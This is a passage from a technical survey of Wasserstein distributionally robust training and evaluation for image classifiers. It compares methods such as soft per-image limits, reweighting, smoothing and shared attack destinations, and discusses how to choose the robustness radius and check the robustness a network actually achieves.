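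Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five networks that already resisted per-image attacks, for up to 20 more epochs (passes through the data). They trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept 10,000 for validation. The table gives percentage test accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The per-image attack may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and the W_2 attack has a budget of the same size shared across the images.

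| Network and its original training data | Unaltered images | Per-image attack | W_2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES network, CIFAR-10 only | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Chen and Lee, CIFAR-10 only | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Gowal's group, extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| Cui's group, 20 million synthetic images | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
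| Wang's group, 20 million synthetic images | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Before fine-tuning, these networks were 14 to 19 points less accurate against attacks that shared one budget across images than against attacks with a separate limit of the same size for each image, so their resistance to per-image attacks had only partly carried over. Fine-tuning improved accuracy against shared-budget attacks in every case. It also improved accuracy against per-image attacks for networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10, but reduced it for networks originally trained on much more data than the fine-tuning used.

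The true gains are probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. It gives the best of eight configurations for each network, and the test attack is the one used in training, without the split into minibatches. The baseline is each network before fine-tuning, but 20 more epochs of standard adversarial training might have produced part of the improvement. The results also depended on which layers were retrained and on the learning rate. Retraining only the last layer made the TRADES network less robust but worked best for the two networks trained on synthetic images. Retraining all of Cui's network at the higher learning rate cut its accuracy on unaltered images to 64% or less.

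### A soft limit for each image

Bui and colleagues start from a ball that reproduces standard adversarial training. Its transport cost equals the distance moved up to ε and is infinite beyond that, and the average cost can be at most ε. No image can then move farther than ε, so the average cost never exceeds ε. The shared budget therefore has no effect, the best λ is zero, and each image has its own limit. The same argument applies to TRADES and to MART, a variant that gives more weight to images the network classifies with low confidence.

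To obtain something new, they let images cross the limit at a higher price. Beyond ε, a move of length d costs

$$\varepsilon+\frac{d-\varepsilon}{\tau}$$

where τ is a small positive number. With τ = ½, moving an image by 1.5ε costs 2ε, so another image has to stay where it is. The result is a ball of the u = 1 kind with a steeper charge for long moves.

Training also updates λ, using the minibatch rule described earlier to keep the average transport cost near ε. The attack starts from a random point near each image and takes ten steps on CIFAR-10. Each step first moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the image back towards the original with a force proportional to λ.

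Bui and colleagues argue that the learned λ carries information from one image to another. It does so only weakly in this algorithm, because the steps have a fixed size regardless of how steep the loss is at each image, and that steepness should determine each image's share of the budget. Their measurements are consistent with this. By the end of training, 77.9% of the pixel changes were larger than ε, but none exceeded 1.1ε. The attack was therefore close to a per-image attack with a slightly larger limit, and some of the gain may come from the larger limit alone.

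They compared accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, with l_∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

| Training loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 88.9 → 90.0 | 42.5 → 44.8 | 39.3 → 41.9 |
| TRADES | 90.9 → 92.2 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 46.7 → 47.8 |
| MART | 90.6 → 92.3 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 44.8 → 48.5 |

The soft limit did better in all nine comparisons. However, these tests used 1,000 images, which gives an accuracy near 45% a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smallest gains are weak evidence on their own. With a larger network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the soft limit raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

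The most striking difference appeared on MNIST under attacks larger than those used in training. At a limit of 0.375, accuracy was 6.8% with standard adversarial training and 79.2% with the soft-limit version. These larger limits were tested with only one type of attack, which could overstate what the network can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gains averaged 3 points.

### Reweighting against robust overfitting

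In long runs of adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then declines, even though the training loss keeps falling. This decline, called robust overfitting, typically begins soon after the first reduction of the learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that the soft-limit method also has this problem. They attribute it to the gap between the sample and the true distribution, which is not captured by modelling only an attacker who perturbs images.

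Their attacker acts twice, first moving the images within a Wasserstein ball and then changing their weights, subject to a limit γ on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In each minibatch, the program runs the attack of Bui and colleagues, so in practice u = 1, and then looks for the weights w_i that make the weighted loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{1/n}{w_i}\le\gamma,\quad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i=1$$

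Here ℓ_i is the loss of attacked image i. The solution has the form w_i = a/(b − ℓ_i), with the constants a and b chosen to meet the two constraints. For two images with losses 0 and 1, and γ = 0.1, the weights become 0.29 and 0.71, and the weighted average loss rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Training therefore gives more weight to the images the network still gets wrong.

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. "Best" in the table is the highest accuracy on attacked test images at any epoch, and "final" is the accuracy after the last epoch. The attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Holistic robust training, an earlier method, also adds a Kullback-Leibler limit, but to standard adversarial training.

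| Method | Unaltered images | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| Soft limit | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 |
| Holistic robust training | 84.0 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| Soft limit with reweighting | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 |

Reweighting reduces the decline from 6.6 points to 3.4 and gives the best final network, but it also lowers the peak. Someone who uses a validation set to stop near the best epoch would do better with the soft limit alone, or even with standard adversarial training. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100 and with a larger network. A higher γ reduces the overfitting further but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 84.8% at γ = 0 to 80.4% at γ = 0.2.

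Under the method's theorem, the robust training loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the loss under attack on new data. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale because it requires γn to exceed the number of small balls needed to cover the input space, multiplied by a logarithm. For 50,000 images, γ = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, about 900 balls of radius 0.016 would have to cover the space. Liu, Wang and colleagues reply that CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent directions, but covering even a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about 10^39 such balls.

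### Smoothing the maximum

So far, every method has relied on ascent from the data and has kept one attacked input per image. If another maximum is equally high, the update of θ ignores it. Smoothing lets all inputs contribute by replacing the maximum for a training point (x, y) with

$$\mu\,\log\,\mathbb E_{x'}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^{u}}{\mu}\Big)\Big]$$

where x′ is a uniformly random input from the permitted set and μ > 0. The exponential favours inputs with a high penalised loss, and as μ goes to zero the expression rises to the true maximum. Its gradient with respect to θ is an average of the loss gradients at all inputs, weighted by the exponential.

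In the single-ReLU example, the exact derivative with respect to the ReLU's weight is ⅛, but local ascent gives zero. The smoothed problem with μ = 0.01 gives about 0.12. Its best λ is about 0.203, and its worst-case distribution places about an eighth of the probability near 2.5, as the exact one does.

Liu, Khan and colleagues fix ε, learn λ together with θ, and reduce μ during training. They prove that the limit points of their method are stationary points of the original Wasserstein problem, without assuming that the loss is smooth or concave in the input. Reducing both μ and the gradient of the smoothed objective to a level a takes on the order of 1/a³ updates and 1/a⁵ training examples.

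Sinkhorn smoothing has almost the same form, with λη in place of μ and η fixed. It comes from adding an entropy term to the transport cost, so that the attacker spreads each point's mass over a cloud instead of sending it to one or two places. Since η does not shrink, the method solves a smoothed problem instead of the original one. When λ is small, the smoothing fades and the gradients can change arbitrarily fast. Wang, Gao and Xie, who designed an algorithm for this problem, assume that the best λ stays above some positive number and that the loss is convex in θ.

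In many dimensions, a uniformly random input almost never lands near a maximum. The error bound of Liu, Khan and colleagues grows with the number of coordinates. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it guarantees a smoothing error of 0.1 only when μ is about a millionth or less, and such a small μ gives nearly all the weight to a tiny part of the space. Their experiments instead run local ascent first and draw 32 inputs around the result. This is computationally practical, but it misses distant maxima just as local ascent alone does.

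One experiment applied the method to the newsvendor problem with 100 simulated demands, u = 2 and ε = 1. The method reached a lower worst-case cost than Sinkhorn smoothing or plain gradient ascent and descent. The set-up required λ to be at least 7, and λ quickly fell to 7 and stayed there. The experiment therefore does not test the method's main theoretical advantage over Sinkhorn smoothing, which appears when λ approaches zero.

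### Sharing destinations between images

Better inner maximisation produces a better model, at least when the loss is convex in θ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that gradient descent with an imperfect attacker ends within some distance of the best penalised objective, given by a term that shrinks with the number of updates plus the average amount by which the attacks fell short of the maximum. They then look for a flaw in local ascent that a program can detect without knowing the true maximum.

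The flaw is that local ascent can move images further than necessary. If two attacked images could exchange destinations and travel less in total, the attack was not optimal, because the exchange would reduce the penalty without changing the attacked distribution or its loss. In one of the paper's examples, with λ = 3, local ascent takes the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances total 36.6, but exchanging the destinations would reduce this to 28.0. In an optimal attack, neither an exchange between two points nor a longer cycle of exchanges can reduce the total.

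The first remedy is to share the points reached by gradient ascent across the minibatch. In each round, the algorithm evaluates each image's penalised loss at the points the other images have reached, moves the image to the one where that loss is highest, and continues the ascent from there. In the single-ReLU example at λ = 0.1, the training point at 0 climbs to x = 1 and stops with a penalised loss of 0.10. A second training point at 2 starts on the steep slope and climbs to 7. The first point can then jump to 7, where its penalised loss is 0.90, and continue the ascent to its true maximum at 5, where its penalised loss is 1.30.

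Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for every λ > 0, the probability that this method finds near-optimal attacks approaches 1 as the minibatch grows. The theorem removes the condition λ > L/2, but the space of images has far too many dimensions for a practical minibatch to cover. The number of comparisons in each round also grows with the square of the minibatch size.

The second remedy rules out wasteful exchanges. Exchanges offer no saving exactly when the map from images to attacked images is the gradient (or, at kinks, a subgradient) of a convex function. This method therefore trains a second network ψ, whose output is a convex function of its input, and sends each image x to ∇ψ(x). Positive weights between layers and convex, nondecreasing activation functions keep ψ convex. Training starts with ψ close to ½‖x‖², whose gradient leaves every image in place, then alternates between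 several updates of ψ that strengthen the attack and one update of θ. The same map serves all images and carries over between minibatches, so the attack does not have to restart for each one.

Neither remedy makes the attack optimal. Leaving every image in place wastes no transport either, and it is a useless attack.

### Results of the newer methods on images and control

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared eight ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier. They attacked the test images using AutoAttack, with an l_2 limit of 0.5 on each image. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage at five levels of severity. "Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampling" is another way to draw attacked inputs from an entropy-smoothed worst case.

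| Training method | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Corrupted, average | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 81.9 | not given |
| Standard adversarial | 90.1 | 50.3 | 79.9 | 659 |
| Penalised, local ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 79.2 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn smoothing | 90.0 | 49.6 | 79.4 | 6,241 |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampling | 91.0 | 50.4 | 81.1 | 6,396 |
| Map from an unrestricted network | 89.5 | 44.3 | 77.3 | 11,051 |
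| Ascent with pooled destinations | 91.4 | 54.5 | 83.2 | 3,612 |
| Map from a convex network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 4,037 |

Penalised training with plain ascent is slightly worse than standard adversarial training here and takes twice as long. Sinkhorn smoothing takes more than nine times as long and does no better. Only the two new methods clearly beat standard adversarial training, by 4 and 7 points, but they take five to six times as long. An unrestricted second network does worst among the robust methods, so a learned attacker alone doesn't explain the convex network's result.

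The robust methods improve accuracy on corrupted images mainly when the corruption is severe. At the worst level, pooled destinations give 74.5% accuracy and ordinary training gives 68.4%, but at the mildest level ordinary training is ahead by 2 points. Ordinary training is also more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two sets of newly collected photographs, so the robust methods do not protect against a natural change in the source of the photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, ordinary training scores 87.1%, compared with 82.6% for the convex map.

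It is less clear that wasted transport explains the gains. If every image moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour in the data, each destination is closer to its own starting point than to any other, so exchanging destinations cannot reduce the total transport. Different CIFAR-10 photographs are usually much more than 1 apart in the l_2 norm, so attacks of size 0.5 rarely involve wasted transport. The training attacks may have been larger than the test attacks, or the convex network may help in another way, perhaps by making the attack vary smoothly from image to image.

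The geometric argument is more convincing when the attacker controls only a few numbers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested the cart and pole again, with trials of up to 1,000 steps and an attacker who changes the pole's mass and length under a penalty of λ = 1. The program trained against the convex map kept the pole up longest under every variation of the physics, including heavier poles, shorter poles and stronger gravity outside the training range. The program trained against pooled destinations came second each time. With only two uncertain numbers, a minibatch covers the possibilities well, which is the situation the theorem about large minibatches describes.

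### The methods side by side

In the table, L is again the maximum change in the loss gradient per unit of movement. The exponent and the fixed quantity are those that each method's designers or later testers used.

| Method | Exponent u | Fixed quantity | Guarantee | Cost per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised training | 2 | λ | Approaches a stationary point if λ > L/2 | 15 ascent steps per image |
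| First-order distributional training | 2 | ε | Attack correct to first order in ε | 20 attack steps per image, plus gradients for 10% of the training set |
| Soft limit | 1, with a higher price beyond ε | ε | None for the computed attack | 10 attack steps per image |
| Soft limit with reweighting | 1 | ε and γ | Bound on the loss under attack, too weak to apply to CIFAR-10 | 10 attack steps per image, plus a small convex program |
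| Smoothing with shrinking μ | 2 | ε | Limit points are stationary for the original problem if the gradient estimates are accurate enough | Local ascent, then 32 sampled inputs per point |
| Sinkhorn smoothing | 2 | λ and η | Solves a smoothed problem if the loss is convex in θ and λ stays away from zero | Sampling for every image |
| Ascent with pooled destinations | 2 | λ | Near-optimal attacks as the minibatch grows | Repeated ascent, plus comparisons between all pairs in the minibatch |
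| Map from a convex network | 2 | λ | No wasteful exchanges, but not an optimal attack | Several updates of a second network |

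## Setting the radius and checking the robustness obtained

For every method in the table above, the user has to supply a radius ε, or a penalty λ that implies one. After training, the user also has to check how robust the network is, since none of these methods computes the exact worst case.

### Two reasons for having a radius

A Wasserstein ball around the sample can guard against sampling error, which arises because the n training points only approximate the true distribution P, or against an attack or shift that makes the data in use differ from P itself. The radius should shrink as n grows if it is meant for sampling error, but it should stay fixed if it is meant for an attack, because an attacker who can change every colour value by 8/255 can do so regardless of the number of training images.

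If the sample lies within a of P and the attack moves P by at most b, the attacked distribution lies within a + b of the sample by the triangle inequality, so a radius of a + b covers both sampling error and the attack. Bai and colleagues give a related bound that keeps the radius at b. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement, the worst-case loss within b of P exceeds the worst-case loss within b of the sample by at most La.

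The attack radius has to be based on knowledge of the threat, and it should be small enough to leave the true label recognisable. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and l_∞ distances, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. If there are ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than 10% right. Validation on unaltered data can help only with the radius for sampling error, not the attack radius, because those data contain no attacks.

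### Covering the true distribution

In the strict sense, guarding against sampling error requires a ball large enough to contain P. The worst-case loss over the ball is then at least the true expected loss for every θ simultaneously. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn built their guarantees on this argument.

In high dimensions the required radius is very large. Bai and colleagues quote a theorem of Fournier and Guillin that, for inputs with d > 2u coordinates, the average distance between the sample and P is at most a constant times n^(−1/d). This rate is slow because moving the mass only a distance r requires most of the space to lie within about r of a training point, and n balls of radius r fill a volume proportional to nr^d.

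A radius ten times smaller therefore takes 10^d times as many training points, which is 100 times as many for d = 2 and 10^100 times as many for d = 100. (The theorem just excludes d = 2 even at u = 1, where the rate gains a logarithmic factor.) For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, halving the radius would take about 10^925 times as many images. If the images vary in only about 26 independent directions, and the rate depends on that number instead of d, a radius ten times smaller still takes 10^26 times as many.

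### Why a much smaller radius can be enough

A ball that contains P protects against every possible loss function, which is more than necessary. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, there are n = 10,000 training points, and an attacker may move inputs anywhere. Suppose also that the only losses of interest are linear, g·x, where g has l_2 length at most 1. The worst-case loss is then the sample average plus ε times the length of g. The true average can exceed the sample average by at most the distance between the sample mean and the true mean of the inputs, which is about 0.03, so a radius slightly above 0.03 protects against all these losses at once. The ball would need a radius of about 3 to contain P, because a typical point of the cube is that far from the nearest training point.

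Later guarantees apply to restricted classes of losses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler, 2022) summarises two that need a radius of order n^(−1/2), where n is the number of data points. Blanchet and colleagues showed that, for fixed dimension d and large n, a ball of this radius is likely to contain some distribution whose best parameters are also the best for the true distribution P. Gao showed that the true loss is at most the robust loss plus a small residual, for all θ at once. At this rate, a tenfold smaller radius takes only 100 times as many points in any dimension, although the constants may still depend on the dimension.

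Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend such bounds to most losses used in deep learning. With high probability, the robust loss on the sample is at least the true expected loss for every model in the family. They assume the following:

- The possible data points form a compact set, which for vectors means closed and bounded.
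- The transport cost is finite and continuous, and it is zero only between identical points. The theorem therefore allows a finite price for changing a label but not an infinite one.
- The losses are continuous and form a compact family with finite Dudley entropy, which measures how many losses it takes to approximate the whole family at each level of precision. The cross-entropy of a ReLU network with bounded weights qualifies, but the 0-1 loss does not.
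- The critical radius is positive. This is the lowest average cost, over all models in the family, of moving the data to the inputs where a model's loss is highest.

The critical radius is also an upper limit on the budget. Beyond it, some model's robust loss around P equals the highest loss that model can have, so the bound is true but uninformative.

Le and Malick bound the average transport cost without taking the u-th root, and their bound shrinks like n^(−1/2). The radius ε used here is the u-th root of that bound, so it shrinks like n^(−1/(2u)). At u = 2 this is n^(−1/4), so a tenfold smaller radius takes 10,000 times as many points.

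The constants are also large. With n training points, the cost limit must exceed α/√n, where α depends on the highest loss, the Dudley entropy and a lower bound on the dual multiplier λ. If all three were 1, α would be about 290 at 95% confidence, and a cost limit of 0.01 would require about 860 million training points. For deep networks, the lower bound on λ is unknown. The theorem therefore explains why small radii can work but does not give a usable value for the radius.

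The best radius can be calculated in one special case, that of linear models with Gaussian inputs when n and d grow in proportion. Aolaritei and colleagues show, for u = 1 and u = 2, that the estimation error at each radius then approaches a fixed value, which they find by solving optimisation problems with at most four unknowns. The best radius is the one where this value is smallest. For u = 2, the result requires d/n to stay below a limit.

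### Guarantees for a fixed attack radius

When the radius represents an attack, the user wants to know whether a model that is robust on the sample is also robust around P, so an upper bound on the loss under P is of limited interest. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, answer this question for a radius that does not change with n.

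Let V be the lowest worst-case loss that any θ achieves around P, and V_n the same quantity around the sample. For every t > 0, the probability that V exceeds V_n by 2D_n + t or more is at most

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{\beta^2}\Big)$$

where β is the highest possible loss, and the same bound applies to V_n exceeding V. D_n measures the complexity of the family of losses and, under suitable conditions, shrinks like n^(−1/2). A second theorem shows that parameters found on the sample come close to the best worst-case loss around P.

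The theorems assume that labels stay fixed and that inputs lie in a convex set. For every θ and label, the loss must lie between 0 and β and change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. All finite transport costs must be below a common limit, so a cost that is a power of the distance requires bounded inputs. For each level of precision, finitely many losses must be enough to approximate the family. The worked example with cost d^u also requires u > 1. The results cover u = ∞ and some forms of the soft limit on each image. Birrell and Shen extend them to classification methods that also reweight the data.

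The bound does not depend on the radius. An earlier bound for u > 1 contained a term that grew without limit as the radius shrank, so it was weak for small attacks, which are of most interest.

For large networks, the complexity term D_n makes the bound too loose to be useful. With β = 1, n = 50,000 and t = 0.01, the probability above is about 0.00005. But the standard estimate of D_n grows like the square root of the number of parameters divided by n. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, this estimate exceeds 100, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

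A held-out test set avoids this problem because the model is fixed before anyone attacks the test images. At u = ∞, each of 10,000 test images counts as a separate trial, and the share that the model classifies correctly under a given attack has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. This standard error does not account for the possibility that a better attack exists.

### Bounding the worst case from both sides

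For a trained network, an explicit attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as long as the attacked distribution stays in the ball. The dual gives an upper bound for any λ ≥ 0, even one that isn't optimal, if the program has found every inner maximum.

For the 0-1 loss, both bounds on the worst-case error can be computed from distances to the decision boundary. An attack finds misclassified inputs, which are at least as far away as the boundary, so their distances give a lower bound on the error. Verification methods compute a distance within which the label provably cannot change. This is at most the distance to the boundary, so it gives an upper bound. In the earlier example of four points at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with u = 1 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case error is 0.583. If an attack overestimates every distance by 10%, moving the nearest points first gives a lower bound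 of 0.553. If verification certifies half of each true distance, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.875.

The lower bound counts only if the attack respects the budget. When each test point moves whole, from x_i to x_i′, the quantity to check is

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i'-x_i\|_p^{\,u}\Big)^{1/u}$$

where the sum includes the points that did not move. For split points, each part counts in proportion to its mass, and at u = ∞ one takes the largest distance. The calculation should use the final images, after any rounding.

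Using the wrong exponent can make a large difference. If an attack moves 10% of the images by 0.3 and leaves the rest alone, the average distance is 0.03, which is within a W_1 budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). At u = 2, the relevant distance is the root mean square, which is 0.095, about three times the same budget.

This quantity is the cost of one particular transport plan, so the true Wasserstein distance may be smaller. An attack that passes the check is therefore admissible. Finding the exact distance means solving a transportation problem between the original and attacked points, which could show that the attack has not used its full budget.

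### How to recognise a false upper bound

In the one-ReLU example, local ascent gave a false upper bound of 0.20, when the true worst-case loss was 0.25. One might hope to catch such an error by comparing the computed dual value with the average loss at the points the ascent has found. But the difference between the two is always

$$\lambda\Big(\varepsilon^{u}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i'-x_i\|_p^{\,u}\Big)$$

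which is λ times the unused budget. If the points use the whole budget, the two numbers agree exactly, whether or not the ascent found the right maxima. In the one-ReLU example both are 0.20.

More useful tests look for evidence that the search has missed something:

- **Restarts.** Keep λ fixed and repeat the inner search from other starting points. If the penalised loss rises at any data point, the earlier bound was too low. In the one-ReLU example, a start at x = 3 is enough to expose the error. If nothing rises, the bound may still be false.
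- **Unused budget.** If λ is positive and the points leave much of the budget unspent, then either λ is too high, which makes the bound loose but valid, or the search has missed distant points where the penalised loss is higher. Lowering λ and adding restarts helps to tell these apart.
- **Invalid inputs.** If the search leaves the valid range, for example with negative pixel values, the points do not form an admissible attack. A maximum over the larger space still gives a valid upper bound, though a looser one. Clipping the points afterwards can make the bound false, because a clipped point is usually not the best point inside the range.

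If a separate attack stays within the budget and achieves a loss above the supposed upper bound, the bound is false. In the one-ReLU example, the true worst-case distribution stays within the budget and gives a loss above the bound.

### The first distributional attacks on image classifiers

According to Bai and colleagues, even researchers who trained against Wasserstein balls before 2023 tested their networks with per-image attacks. Bai and colleagues built a 50-step attack from the first-order rule for sharing the budget and ran it on leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers trained to resist attacks.

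The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10. The DLR loss compares the correct class's score with the highest other score and divides the difference by the spread of the top three scores. The rectified version is zero for images the network already misclassifies.

| Attack | l_∞, ε = 8/255 | l_2, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per image, AutoAttack | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| W_2, cross-entropy | 61.3% | 74.6% |
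| W_2, DLR | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| W_2, rectified DLR | 45.5% | 61.7% |

The W_2 ball contains the W_∞ ball, so in each column the true accuracy under W_2 attacks cannot be higher than under per-image attacks. Three of the four results with unrectified losses are higher, so those attacks failed. They waste budget on images that are already misclassified. With the rectified loss, accuracy is 12 to 14 points lower than under per-image attacks.

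Bai and colleagues also give a fast estimate that needs no long attack. Let v be the average loss on unaltered data, w the average loss on misclassified images, and v_ε the worst-case loss. If the average losses on correct and incorrect images hardly change, the rise in v comes from images crossing from one group to the other, and

$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy on unaltered data}}\approx\frac{w-v_\varepsilon}{w-v}$$

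With v = 0.8, w = 2.8 and v_ε = 1.2, the network keeps about 80% of its accuracy. The first-order formula gives v_ε from the gradients. For 100 images on a large network, the estimate takes 1.5 seconds, while AutoAttack takes about 40 minutes.

In theory, the ratio is a lower bound on the accuracy kept, but only in the limit of small ε. At ε = 8/255, the supposed lower bound exceeded the measured accuracy of some networks. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing many networks quickly but does not certify any of them.

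### When the loss ranks models wrongly

Even an exact worst-case loss can mislead a user who cares about errors. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* identifies which losses always rank models in the same order as their worst-case error. To do so for every sample, radius and pair of models, the loss must, for each label, take one fixed value on correct predictions and a higher value on errors, with the same gap for all labels. In effect, only the 0-1 loss qualifies. Cross-entropy fails because it also decreases as the model becomes more confident in predictions that are already correct.

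A model with a lower worst-case cross-entropy can have a much higher worst-case error. Suppose there are two classes, one data point and u = 2, with ε = 0.1. Model A gives the correct class a probability of almost 1 everywhere except at one input, 0.1026 away from the data point, where it gives both classes ½. A tie counts as an error. Within the budget, an attacker can move 95% of the mass to that input, so the worst-case error is 95% and the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.95 · log 2 = 0.658. Model B gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 everywhere, so it makes no errors under any attack, but its worst-case cross-entropy is higher, at 0.673.

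The theorem allows models as erratic as A, whose output jumps at a single input, so it does not show how often trained networks are misranked. The paper also compares eight pretrained CIFAR-10 networks with a reference network on the full test set. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the reference, for u = 1, 2 and ∞. Each of the paper's more extreme reversals uses a single image chosen to produce it.

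### An attack that aims at errors directly

The paper's own attack uses scores to search for nearby errors but counts misclassifications when it spends the budget. For each correctly classified image, it proceeds as follows:

1. Pick the wrong classes with the highest scores (three of them for CIFAR-10).
2. For each one, take up to 16 steps of size ε/4 in the direction that raises its score most relative to the correct class, and stop at the first error.
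3. Repeatedly halve the segment between the last correct point and the first wrong one, to find an error close to the boundary.
4. Keep the nearest error found.

A linear program then divides each image's mass between its original position and its candidates to maximise the error within the budget. When each image has one candidate, this means attacking the images closest to their candidates first, as Ho-Nguyen and Wright did for linear classifiers. The result is a lower bound on the worst-case error. The search goes no further than 4ε from each image, so it can miss errors that a W_1 attacker could cause within the budget.

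The table shows accuracy in per cent. Distances are measured in l_∞, with ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. The "earlier" attack is by Bai and colleagues. The per-image column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tested.

| Network | Unaltered | Per image | W_2, earlier | W_2, new | W_1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson's group, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 73.8 | 58.7 | 42.6 | 28.5 |
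| Wang's group, smaller network, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 34.7 | 21.7 |
| Sehwag's group, CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 25.2 | 12.9 |
| Addepalli's group, CIFAR-100 | 65.5 | 27.7 | 14.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Salman's group, ResNet-18, ImageNet | 52.9 | 25.3 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At u = 2, the robust networks' accuracy is 10 to 22 points lower under the new attack than under the earlier one. The fine-tuned networks in the previous section kept 50% to 58% accuracy under W_2 attacks of the earlier kind, so those figures are probably too high.

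Much of the gain comes from how the attack allocates its budget. For Sehwag's network, the paper also tested the earlier search with a second, larger radius added, the errors it found moved back towards the boundary, and the mass divided by the linear program. These changes lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 31.4%, and the new search lowered it further, to 25.2%. Splitting images contributes almost nothing, since at most one of the 10,000 has to be split. The new search is not always the strongest at u = 1, where candidates from the earlier search reduced accuracy to zero on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in the table.

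*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* allows any real vector as input, and its published search does not keep pixel values in range. Clipping an attacked image to that range would not increase its l_∞ distance from the original, but it might restore the correct label. The true accuracy against valid images could therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows.

### Equal radii do not mean equal attacks

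In the table, Sehwag's network has an accuracy of 55.5% against per-image attacks (u = ∞), 25.2% at u = 2 and 12.9% at u = 1, all with ε = 8/255. The three attacks differ greatly in strength at this radius. An attacker who perturbs only a tenth of the images can move each of them by 80/255 at u = 1, about 25/255 at u = 2 and 8/255 at u = ∞.

One way to compare the exponents is to find the radius at which each allows the same error rate. Suppose a classifier labels all images correctly, and their distances from the decision boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To misclassify half of them, an attacker needs a radius of 0.5 at u = ∞, 0.204 at u = 2 and 0.125 at u = 1. The ratios between these radii depend on the spread of distances, so there is no fixed conversion from one exponent to another.

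It is sounder to start from the threat and calculate its size for the chosen exponent u. For the hospital that replaces one scanner in ten, the radius is 0.3 at u = 1, 0.95 at u = 2 and 3 at u = ∞. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with ε, u, the norm and the scale of the inputs.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A larger radius usually makes a model worse on unaltered data, even with unlimited training data. Mehrabi and colleagues derive the best possible combinations of ordinary and worst-case loss for several models at u = 2.

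In linear regression, the worst-case loss is (√MSE + ε‖θ‖_q)², so shrinking θ reduces ε‖θ‖_q but raises √MSE. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the true coefficients have l_2 length 1, the noise has variance 1, and ε = 0.5 in the l_2 norm. The best trade-offs between the two terms are then scaled-down copies of the true coefficients.

| Scale of the coefficients | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
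|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 1.09 | 1.94 |
| 42% | 1.33 | 1.87 |

The last row has the lowest worst-case loss. The middle row achieves 80% of the last row's reduction in worst-case loss with about a quarter of the increase in nominal loss, so someone who cares about both losses has little reason to choose the last row.

The trade-off can also vanish. Mehrabi and colleagues consider linear classifiers for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances and distances are measured in the l_2 norm, the classifier that points along μ minimises both the ordinary error and the worst-case error.

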